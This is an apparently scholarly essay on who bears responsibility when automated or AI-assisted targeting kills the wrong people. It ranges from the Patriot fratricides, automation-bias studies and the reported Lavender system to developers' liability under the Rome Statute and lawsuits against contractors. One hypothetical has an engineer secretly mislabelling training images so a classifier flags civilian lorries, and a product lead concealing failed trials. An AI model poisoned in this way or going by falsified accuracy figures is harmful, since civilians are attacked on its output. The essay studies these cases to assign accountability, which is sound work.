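The Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq made the opposite mistake by believing their computers. On 23 March 2003 a US battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew thought it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed.

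The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), traced the mistake to the classification rule. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived, which cut them off from the wider picture of allied flights. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

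A broad rule makes sense if missing one missile could kill a crew and friendly aircraft are rare. Over Iraq, friendly aircraft were common and the Iraqi air force wasn't flying. The launcher classifier had the same problem in the valley. Whoever wrote the Patriot's criteria may have had good reasons, but someone needed to revisit the criteria before sending the battery to Kuwait.

On 2 April another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre, a former soldier, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready, without waiting for a further human decision. The order would have been sensible if the system had been set to wait for one.

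The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed these cases in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed badly. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem, since exercises had revealed it many times.

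Neither inquiry blamed only the crews, which shows that investigators can avoid Elish's trap if they ask who wrote the rules and who designed the training. The board's remedy was to give operators more control, which helps only if they learn when the computer is likely to be wrong. Otherwise the Army has given them a larger share of the blame for errors they have not been trained to recognize.

### Why people believe the machine

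Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them, or to follow the machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or recommends the wrong action in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an aid that was usually right. The gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without it. When it recommended the wrong action, about 65 per cent of responses followed the advice, although the gauges contradicted it.

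The aid could still be useful. Suppose an aid catches 99 events in 100 and its user catches 59 per cent of whatever it misses. Together they miss about four events in 1,000, while a person working alone misses 30. An army could reasonably prefer the aid. But it should then expect the operator to catch only a little over half of the events the aid misses, and it can't fairly treat each one that gets through as the operator's personal failing.

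*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment closer to military targeting than having students monitor gauges. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves, and descriptions of the adviser's reliability also affected their choices.

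The results suggest that a short introductory course could worsen operators' judgment by giving them just enough knowledge to trust the system without questioning it. This is an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not test the same people before and after training. Their participants were also members of the public, with nobody's life at stake. Professional training might reduce the bias, although the Patriot crews' professional training taught them to trust the software.

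Other research has found less bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice to a human expert's. So developers can't assume that every operator will defer to the software. They have to test their own systems with the people who will use them, at the speed those people will have to work.

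### Twenty seconds

The most disputed example of human approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army allowed wide use of the system after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer, who described his own contribution as a stamp of approval, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day.

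By these accounts, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings and a woman's name meant that the machine had made a mistake. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Many of them would be men, so the check could catch very few of the mistakes the officers described.

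If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve every name in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of deaths, and the true error rate depends on whom the army counted as a militant. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, part of the error came from the training data, before any officer saw a name.

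The Israel Defense Forces deny using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They say that the software in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that their rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful.

The officers are anonymous, and some may prefer to describe themselves as rubber stamps because it makes them less responsible. But the military also has an obvious interest, and its statement about what the rules require can be true even if analysts under pressure ignored them. Records of when an analyst opened a file, what else they looked at and when they approved it would do much to settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

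Someone who approves a target makes a real decision only if something they might find out could lead them to say no. An officer who reads the intercepted messages and knows the neighbourhood can make a real decision, even if they agree with the machine nearly every time. An officer who checks only the target's sex can reject a woman but has no way to make a real decision about a man. If the reports are accurate, the people who chose the threshold, accepted the 90 per cent figure and settled for this check had already made most of the decision. The officer still bears some of the blame, because he knew that the machine made mistakes and that he was approving deaths after 20 seconds' thought.

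### Whether anyone can refuse

Commanders can fairly reply that they accept their posts knowing what the job involves and are free to say no. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes had told headquarters he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. His air-warfare adviser urged him to do so, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired when it was about ten miles away. Nobody forced him to fire, and he had already shown he could resist advice.

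However, the delay gained him less than two minutes, during which he was also directing a gun battle and his staff brought him more of the same bad information. The delay could help only if someone used it to check that information, and the adviser he relied on to do so had stopped looking at the data.

Workload can also take away the choice. The targeting officer in the valley has thirty alerts waiting. If a proper check means asking for another picture and reading the intercepted messages, it might take ten minutes, so thirty checks would take five hours. The officer can refuse any single alert, but can't check them all without stopping the operation, which is the theatre commander's decision. A commander who demands the list by noon limits how carefully the officer can check it. The freedom to refuse is therefore a stronger reason to blame commanders, who control the pace, than to blame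 the people who work at it.

The management scholar Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concludes that armies should stop relying on last-minute human approval. He argues that in combat, a tired person with no more information than the machine is unlikely to correct it. He wants people who have time to think and can be held accountable to decide in advance how to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing a civilian. Operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing and intervene when it does. He would hold engineers and procurement officers to the same standards of accountability the military applies to soldiers, so that someone who ignored a known fault would be held more responsible than someone who made an honest mistake.

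Santoro is right that a product lead choosing a threshold has more influence over civilian deaths than an officer with eleven seconds. His argument is weaker where a person could easily know more than the machine does, as when a phone call to a farmer might save the lorry driver. People are also bad at watching for trouble. Elish notes that pilots' attention tends to drift as automation takes over. If the system fails while the monitor is distracted, the monitor again becomes the crumple zone and takes the blame for the failure.

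### What designers owe the operator

An operator can't weigh doubts that the display doesn't show. In the valley case, the interface designer should have kept the score of 0.87 and shown beside it that only about one alert in nine is right in similar terrain. On the Vincennes, a mark showing that Aegis had not matched the Mode II signal to any aircraft would have given the supervisor reason to be careful. Too many warnings would have made things worse in a noisy room, so designers have to find out which doubts would change a decision and show those first.

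Only the armed force can give its officers time to check what they approve, but the developer can measure how long competent users take to find planted mistakes and tell the buyer that any faster approval is not a real check. The developer can also have the software record how long each approval takes. When the threat leaves no time to check, as in Simpson's example of the ship, the honest course is to describe the weapon as automatic.

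Rejecting an attack should be as easy as approving it. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation, a tired officer will approve. If nobody answers an alert, the system should not attack, except in the few defensive roles where doing nothing is more dangerous. The officer also needs an "I can't tell" option that sends the case to someone with more time, and superiors should not hold rejections against the officer.

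An army can test whether its officers catch wrong alerts. Airports run a similar test on screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In exercises, a targeting unit could plant alerts it knows to be wrong and count how many its officers reject. If they approve nearly all of them at the usual pace, their commander knows before the first strike that their approval offers almost no protection against errors.

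## Criminal responsibility of developers

A targeting officer who approves an unlawful strike may face a court martial. To convict a developer of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to link the developer's work, perhaps done years earlier, to an attack that someone else ordered. The prosecutor would also have to prove what the developer knew and intended while doing that work.

Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) points out that international criminal law usually focuses on political leaders, commanders and the people who carry out an attack, although the harm may start with a design choice or training data. In *Scapegoats!*, Seixas Nunes criticizes some scholars for scapegoating commanders and others for scapegoating the weapons, and argues that designers and programmers are potentially liable too.

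Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created it, the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals, so it could try the product lead in the valley case but not the company. The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place in a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the accused is a national of one, though the UN Security Council can refer other cases to it. National courts can also try war crimes, and their rules differ.

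### Taking part in a war crime

The charge that best fits the strike on the pipe lorry is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the Statute almost always defines such crimes by conduct rather than result. Someone who deliberately fires at a farmer and misses has therefore committed the crime, while an officer who kills the farmer after honestly mistaking the farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher has not.

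Article 25 sets out the ways a person can take part. Three of them matter most for developers.

| Role | What the developer does | Special mental requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator, 25(3)(a) | commits the crime alone, with others, or through another person, who may be innocent | none beyond the general rule |
| Assistant, 25(3)(c) | helps someone commit the crime, for example by providing the means | acts "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime |
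| Contributor to a group crime, 25(3)(d) | contributes intentionally, in some other way, to a crime by a group with a common purpose | aims to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or knows that the group intends to commit the crime |

An engineer who sells targeting software to a militia purely for money, knowing that it plans a massacre, might escape conviction for assisting the crime because the massacre was not her purpose. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to read "purpose". Under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, however, knowing what the group intended is enough. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under that provision, partly because he had helped supply weapons to the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro.

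Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires a prosecutor to prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes a strict reading of Article 30, under which awareness that a consequence might occur is not enough. That reading excludes recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. The ICC followed it in Katanga's case.

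### Three developers

If an engineer who hates the valley's farmers secretly trains the launcher classifier to flag their lorries, and the officers approve the strikes in good faith, the natural charge against the engineer is perpetration through another person. The engineer intends civilians to die and uses the officers to kill them. The charge applies even though the officers are innocent.

Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, considers such cases unlikely because developers have little to gain from them and colleagues would notice the corrupted code. Colleagues would be less likely to notice with a trained classifier, because the engineer could mislabel a few thousand pictures without changing any code. The result would look much like that of the annotation manager's honest but bad rule about tarpaulins. A prosecutor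 would probably need messages or other evidence of the engineer's motive.

Now suppose that the product lead ran a trial over farmland before the sale, found that about eight alerts in nine were wrong, deleted the results and gave the ministry the figure of 96 per cent. The product lead wanted the contract and had no wish to harm anyone, so the purpose that Article 25(3)(c) requires is hard to prove. There is also no crime to assist, because the deception led the officer to believe sincerely that the lorry was a launcher. For the same reason, the army is not a group with a criminal purpose.

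The prosecutor could still argue that the product lead committed the crime through the innocent officer. The program would raise about 160 false alerts in the valley. If officers approved even one in twenty of them, they would attack eight civilian lorries. The product lead could have known that some lorries would be attacked, though not which ones. But an artillery manufacturer also knows that some of its shells will land in the wrong place, and selling artillery is not a war crime. The prosecutor would have to show that this system was so inaccurate that using it meant attacking civilians and launchers without distinction.

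Courts have treated indiscriminate attacks as a form of attacking civilians, but nobody has settled how inaccurate a weapon must be for its use to count as indiscriminate. The international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) asks in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would be enough. In the valley, 89 per cent of the alerts are wrong. The defence would argue that the product lead expected officers to check the alerts, but that argument would fail if the product lead had seen records of officers approving nearly every alert in eleven seconds. Without such records, an acquittal looks more likely.

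The answer would change if the theatre commander found out that most of the alerts were lorries and ordered the strikes to continue, to drive the farmers out. If the company's support engineers read the order and went on tuning the program, they would know that a group intended to commit a crime and would be contributing to it. Article 25(3)(d) could then apply even if they disliked the plan.

In the original version of the case, the data lead bought the desert pictures because nothing else was available, and nobody at the company tested the program over farmland. They neither meant civilians to be attacked nor knew that they would be, so they are not guilty under the Rome Statute, even if a competent team would have run the test. German law and the US Model Penal Code, however, make negligent homicide a crime. A programmer whose carelessness in writing driving software kills a pedestrian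 could therefore face prison, even though the same carelessness in a weapon would not be a war crime.

### Why command responsibility rarely helps

Article 28 makes superiors criminally responsible when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. A prosecutor need only show that a military commander should have known about the crimes, which is much easier than proving intent. A civilian superior must have known about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

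Few engineers have the control over soldiers that Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires. A product lead can't order a targeting officer to stop, or discipline the officer afterwards. Treating the weapon as the engineer's subordinate doesn't help, because Article 28 applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a machine can't commit one. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), writing about autonomous cyber weapons, stress that people program, deploy and can supervise them. That is a good reason to look for a responsible person, but controlling a weapon doesn't make someone a commander under Article 28.

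A company director could still be liable under command responsibility if the company's own employees operated the weapon and the director ignored clear reports that they were attacking civilians. So could a head of engineering who discovered the engineer's deliberate mislabelling and let it continue. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses adapting command responsibility and the rules on assistance to crimes involving AI. Lawmakers would have to drop the condition that the superior controls the people who commit the crime before command responsibility could apply to an ordinary developer. That would create a new duty to prevent harm that has little in common with existing command responsibility.

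### Code written before the war

The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack asked in 2014 whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. As Winter quotes them, they expected that as weapons became more autonomous, operators would have less control and the developers of the control software would have more. That makes it more important to consider developers. But under the ICC's rules, a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, and a developer may finish a program years before the war in which it contributes to someone's death.

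When a developer's work predates the war, the timing is a bigger obstacle to convicting the developer as a perpetrator than as an assistant. People often help with a crime before it happens, as when someone lends a burglar a crowbar the day before. If the crime takes place in a war, there is a good argument that help given before the war can count. McFarland's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* calls such help "ex ante conduct" and discusses it under developers' liability for aiding and abetting.

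Bo points out in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that developers may also write or update software during a conflict. The Patriot project office, for example, released its corrected software during the Gulf War. Bo goes further and argues that programmers' control begins when they write the program and continues while others use it. That is convincing if the company can change the software remotely or switch it off, but much less so if the army has installed the classifier on a closed network that the company can't reach.

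Even if the law accepts earlier work as assistance, the prosecutor has to prove what the developer knew. An engineer writing code in 2019 can't know that a commander who has not yet been appointed will decide to attack a village in 2026. But an engineer who installs an update in 2026, after reading reports of the first attack, may know what the army intends to do next. Investigators should therefore look for the developer's last update as well as the original code.

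### Which errors belong to a programmer

A prosecutor must also connect the developer's conduct to the attack. Bo starts with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the crime would have happened without that conduct. On its own, the test covers too many people, because nobody would have attacked the lorry without any one of the tarpaulin rule, the threshold, the ministry's purchase and the officer's approval.

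Bo therefore prefers tests that also consider foreseeability, and limits programmers' responsibility to the risks it was their job to prevent. On her account, a programmer might be responsible for a badly designed algorithm that misidentifies targets, or for failing to protect a weapon against a foreseeable form of hacking. But if other people labelled the pictures incorrectly and the programmer couldn't have foreseen it, someone else is responsible for the error. Signal jamming may also be outside the programmer's control. In a parallel discussion of self-driving cars, she says that designing the interface is not the programmer's job.

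On this view, the machine-learning engineer in the valley would not be criminally responsible for the annotation manager's instruction or for the red symbol that replaced the score. That protects people from blame for their colleagues' work, but it gives companies some power over who can be guilty. If no job description includes checking whether the training images match the terrain, nobody has failed to do their job by skipping that check. A court should ask which checks a competent company would have assigned to someone.

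Bo accepts that programmers may eventually understand the problems with training data well enough to have a duty to check for them, but assumes they don't yet. That assumption seems generous to the engineers in the valley case, though they might still lack the intent and knowledge required for a war crime.

### The Zyklon B trial

The closest precedent for prosecuting a supplier is the trial of three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide. A British military court tried them in Hamburg in March 1946. The SS had used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The defence argued that the men had not known about the murders. This was not absurd on its face, because the gas was also ordinarily used to kill lice and other pests.

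The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the prosecution had to prove that the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known it was for killing people. The court convicted the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British executed both men. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician, after the judge advocate said that knowledge could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the sales.

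The case shows that selling a product with a legitimate use is no defence for someone who knows the buyer is using it for murder. It also suggests that prosecutors should look first at executives who can refuse a contract. An engineer who knows about a crime but has no influence over the company's dealings with the army may be in a position like Drosihn's. However, an engineer who personally tunes the software contributes more than Drosihn did.

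According to Winter, McFarland assumes that software developers could be liable in much the same way as the suppliers of Zyklon B. Winter disagrees, citing the 1999 *Tadić* judgment, in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described an aider and abettor as someone whose acts are specifically directed to assisting a particular crime. This objection isn't decisive, because judges at that tribunal later disagreed about whether specific direction was necessary. But the Rome Statute creates a similar problem by requiring that an aider act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. If Tesch, one of the Zyklon B suppliers, sold the gas only for profit, an ICC prosecutor today might do better to charge him under Article 25(3)(d), since the SS was a group that intended to commit murder and the court that tried him found that he knew it.

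The comparison with Tesch fails because the SS men knew they were murdering prisoners, while the targeting officer believes the lorry is a launcher. The product lead is therefore not assisting a murderer. Tesch also kept selling the gas after he learned what it was for, while a developer may have delivered the software before anyone planned an attack. But the developer is more involved than Tesch was in one respect, because the product lead's threshold helps determine which vehicles the army attacks. Tesch's gas had no influence on which prisoners the SS chose to kill. This difference strengthens the case that the developer contributed to the deaths, but it doesn't prove that the developer knew about them.

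### Are machines' mistakes any different?

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller denies that autonomous weapons create a special problem. According to Bo, Heller argues that soldiers are not criminals if they attack a vehicle they genuinely believe to be an enemy tank, or if their normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. He thinks autonomous weapons would be worrying only if they left a larger accountability gap than human soldiers already do. He expects them to identify targets more accurately than soldiers, partly because they don't have emotions.

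Bo replies that armies mostly use people and software together, so comparing them as rivals makes little sense. An error may begin with a bad label and end with a hurried approval, and no one can say whether the machine or the officer was at fault. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers choose the wrong target, so it is hard to establish that machines do better. Bo cites Hathaway and Khan's account of how responsibility disappears in ordinary air strikes. The person estimating casualties feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, while the commander trusts the estimate. Afterwards, each can blame the other's part of the process.

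Heller is right that honest mistakes shouldn't become crimes just because software is involved, but his comparison works better for the operator than for the developer. We can reasonably expect more care from a developer who may have months to test a program than from a soldier who may have seconds to identify a tank. A mistake that survives the developer's tests will also recur wherever the army uses the program.

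A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose a targeting staff attacks ten targets a day and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. It makes one mistake a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff attack 100 targets a day, it will make five. Heller could fairly reply that these are still innocent mistakes, but they would cause five times as many deaths for which no court could convict anyone. He says that kind of increase would be worrying.

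Bo wants lawyers to treat a mistaken strike as the product of a whole system of people and machines. That is the right way to investigate a strike, but it doesn't identify a defendant. A court can convict only individuals who meet the legal requirements, so it can't combine ten people's small, honest mistakes into one crime. Bo recognises that lawyers would have to reconsider those requirements. She expects more cases to depend on failures to supervise a system and on the risks that people could foresee.

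A state can be responsible for a violation even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) explains that state responsibility is a collective form of accountability, covering violations by anyone whose conduct is legally attributable to the state. That clearly includes army officers, but it doesn't automatically include engineers at a private company. The state is still responsible for its own decision to use the company's product.

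### Should recklessness be enough?

The product lead who hides the farmland results is the hardest of the three cases, because he or she behaves terribly but may still be innocent of a war crime. That would probably change if recklessness were sufficient for guilt. Under the US Model Penal Code definitions that Bo gives, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial risk, while a negligent person should have noticed the risk but didn't. By these definitions, the product lead is reckless and the data lead is at worst negligent.

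The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has already accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of indiscriminate attacks. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, also seems to assume that recklessness can be enough, since she says nobody is criminally liable when a weapon causes a disaster without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Whether it can be enough under the Rome Statute is still disputed. Bo argues that excluding recklessness would prevent programmers from being convicted of most of the war crimes we should expect, because few programmers will deliberately attack civilians.

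There are good reasons to be cautious about criminalizing risk-taking. Almost every attack carries some risk to civilians, and a commander who accepts a small risk for an important military reason hasn't committed a crime. The law would have to punish only unjustified risks, so judges would have to decide how much risk was justified. Prosecutors might also use the new standard mainly against operators, who are easier to find than developers, leaving operators to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

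A recklessness standard could also discourage testing. If the product lead can be criminally liable only after learning about the false alerts, the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody run the trial. Punishing negligence would remove that incentive, but it would make war criminals of people who had only overlooked a problem. It would be better to require the trial and reserve criminal punishment for people who falsify or hide the results.

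Winter would use another doctrine, joint criminal enterprise, which the Yugoslav tribunal developed. Under its broadest form, a person who joins a criminal plan can also be guilty of crimes outside the plan if they foresaw that someone might commit them and willingly took the risk. It could apply to a developer who helps an army expel a population by force and foresees that soldiers will also commit murder. It doesn't fit the product lead, who joined no criminal plan, because selling targeting software to a ministry is normally lawful. In addition, the ICC applies Article 25, which doesn't contain this form of the doctrine.

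The case for punishing recklessness is strongest when a person knows of a serious and unjustified risk to civilians, has the time and power to reduce or disclose it, and conceals it. This describes the product lead but not the data lead. It rarely describes an officer with thirty alerts waiting. Governments could make such concealment a separate crime with a lower penalty than a war crime. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that the product lead hid the results, and could bring the case before anyone died.

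### No known charges

Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody, including developers, had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. The published accounts of the Minab school strike and the Zaporizhzhia drone attack don't mention charges against any developer.

Self-driving cars offer a rough comparison. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. Bo recounts that the criminal investigation into the company ended in 2019 and that prosecutors later charged the driver. A case against a weapons developer would be considerably harder, because the Uber case fell under ordinary criminal law, which can punish negligence, and followed a public investigation without wartime secrecy.

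On 3 December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. It covers crimes that people commit or facilitate by digital means. The American Society of International Law calls it the first major policy from an international prosecuting authority on how new technologies affect its work. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* describes the policy's approach as technology-neutral, meaning that the Rome Statute can apply to cyber activity as it does to anything else. A developer therefore can't escape the Statute merely because they contributed software rather than a physical weapon.

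The policy doesn't make prosecution easier in other ways. According to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*, the policy leaves the Court's jurisdiction unchanged and covers only crimes already in the Statute. A policy from the prosecutor's office also can't change what judges require under Article 30, so the product lead who hides test results would still have a good chance of acquittal on a war crimes charge.

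Digital Watch notes that the policy also covers offences against the administration of justice, which under Article 70 include intentionally destroying evidence. That offence would be hard to prove if the product lead deleted the farmland results before the sale, when there was no case to obstruct. But if the product lead deleted them to obstruct an ICC investigation into the strike, the Court could convict the product lead of destroying evidence without proving any part in a war crime.

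## Lawsuits against the companies

Even if no developer is guilty of a crime, the families in the valley may want compensation. A civil court can order a company to pay, which the ICC can't do, and the families wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to kill. Carelessness is usually enough, and under some rules they only have to show that the product was defective. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over its test results and explain its choices under oath. For someone like the product lead, who otherwise answers only to an employer, a civil court could be the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

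### The makers of Aegis

Families of four passengers who died on Iran Air flight 655 sued the US government and 12 defence contractors that had equipped the Vincennes. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, they said they were challenging only the careless way the Navy had carried out the President's decision to send warships to the Gulf, not the decision itself. The judge thought courts should examine neither, because the Constitution leaves military operations to the President and courts have no standard for judging how much care is reasonable in battle.

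In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit took a different view of the courts' role. It pointed out that American courts had reviewed wartime naval decisions before, and that awarding damages doesn't require a judge to tell a commander what to do. The families still lost. They had argued that design defects in Aegis contributed to the crew's mistake, but the court rejected the claim without deciding whether the design was defective.

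The court based its reasoning on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence but not over the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. The court thought Congress had three reasons for this exception. Congress didn't want troops to hesitate in battle for fear of a lawsuit. It would have found it odd to compensate the few victims of negligence when troops deliberately harm so many other people in war. And it would have thought that few Americans wanted to punish servicemen for mistakes they made while defending their own lives.

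A company can't claim the government's immunity, but the court held that the exception also pre-empted the claims against the companies, meaning that federal law overrode them. The judges reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to "those against whom force is directed as a result of authorized military action". Without that duty, the companies could not have been negligent, however bad the displays were.

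The court's three purposes fit Captain Rogers much better than they fit the people who designed his screens. Rogers had minutes to decide and believed his ship was in danger. The designers weren't under fire, and more care from them would have helped him. The passengers were also targets only by mistake. The court stressed that their plane had left an airport that military aircraft also used and had flown near a battle, and that its crew had not told the ship it was civilian. But the law of war requires attackers to take precautions against hitting civilians by mistake, so it is strange to hold that the makers of equipment for identifying aircraft owed those civilians no duty of care.

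### Designs the government chose

Military suppliers have another protection, the government contractor defence, which also applies outside combat. In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise but couldn't get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards because water pressure holds an outward-opening hatch shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

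In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that state law can't make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

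The justices reasoned that choosing a military design often means giving up some safety for fighting power. Congress has protected the government from lawsuits over such choices. If families could sue the supplier instead, juries would second-guess the same choices, and suppliers would raise their prices to cover the cost. The first two conditions are meant to show that an official considered the feature. The third removes a supplier's incentive to hide a risk, since disclosing it might lose the contract and, without this condition, hiding it would carry no penalty.

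The U.S. Supreme Court gave two examples of cases the defence does not cover. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has made no decision about the hatches that a lawsuit could interfere with. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling power, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

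The third condition is too weak for software because it covers only dangers the supplier knew about. Like a recklessness standard in criminal law, it could discourage testing, since a company that never ran the farmland trial would have no bad result to disclose. The justices declined to adopt a stricter rule from another appeals court, which would also have required a company that did much of the design to tell the government about alternatives it reasonably knew of. That rule would suit targeting software better, since the developer usually knows the alternatives and the buyer often doesn't know what to ask.

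### The bomber at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked towards a running race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who is permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. The military required its contractors to hire Afghans where possible, and it had approved Nayeb although it knew of his past with the Taliban. But the Army's investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's staff were supposed to escort Nayeb around the base but lost track of him for nearly an hour. They had also let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb.

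Hencely couldn't sue the government for an injury he received in service, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case because, in their view, federal law overrode all such claims when a contractor was taking part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed its instructions.

Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided on 22 April. They said *Boyle* protects a contractor sued for doing what the government told it to do, but the Army had told Fluor to supervise Nayeb. The majority held that a claim conflicts with the federal interest in running a war only if it challenges something that can fairly count as the military's own conduct or decision. It also denied that the Constitution blocks lawsuits about war, citing an 1804 case in which a navy captain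 had to pay for seizing a Danish ship even though he had acted on orders. The ruling sends Hencely's case back to the lower courts, so he hasn't won any money yet.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state law may not interfere with combat operations. He expected this trial to interfere considerably. Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Its lawyers might demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders, and a jury might judge a hiring policy that was part of the strategy for winning the war. A judge might also have to determine what Afghan law required in 2016.

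These worries would be greater in a case about targeting software. The maker of the launcher classifier would certainly point out that an officer approved the strike in eleven seconds, and the court would then have to examine how the army chooses its targets. Alito also noted that under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the Army was partly at fault, because the Army is immune. A software company could end up paying for the mistakes of officers whom nobody can sue. This would be the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the company would take the blame for the people who used its product.

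### Does Koohi still stand?

Neither opinion in *Hencely* mentions *Koohi*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) reports that the decision displaced the tests that the D.C. and Third Circuit appeals courts had used for contractors in combat, but doesn't discuss the Ninth Circuit's test.

A lawyer for the Aegis companies could argue that the two cases have little in common. Hencely was an American soldier whom the staff of Fluor, a services contractor, had failed to protect. The Aegis companies sold equipment, relatives of people the Navy had fired at sued them, and the decision to fire was plainly the Navy's own.

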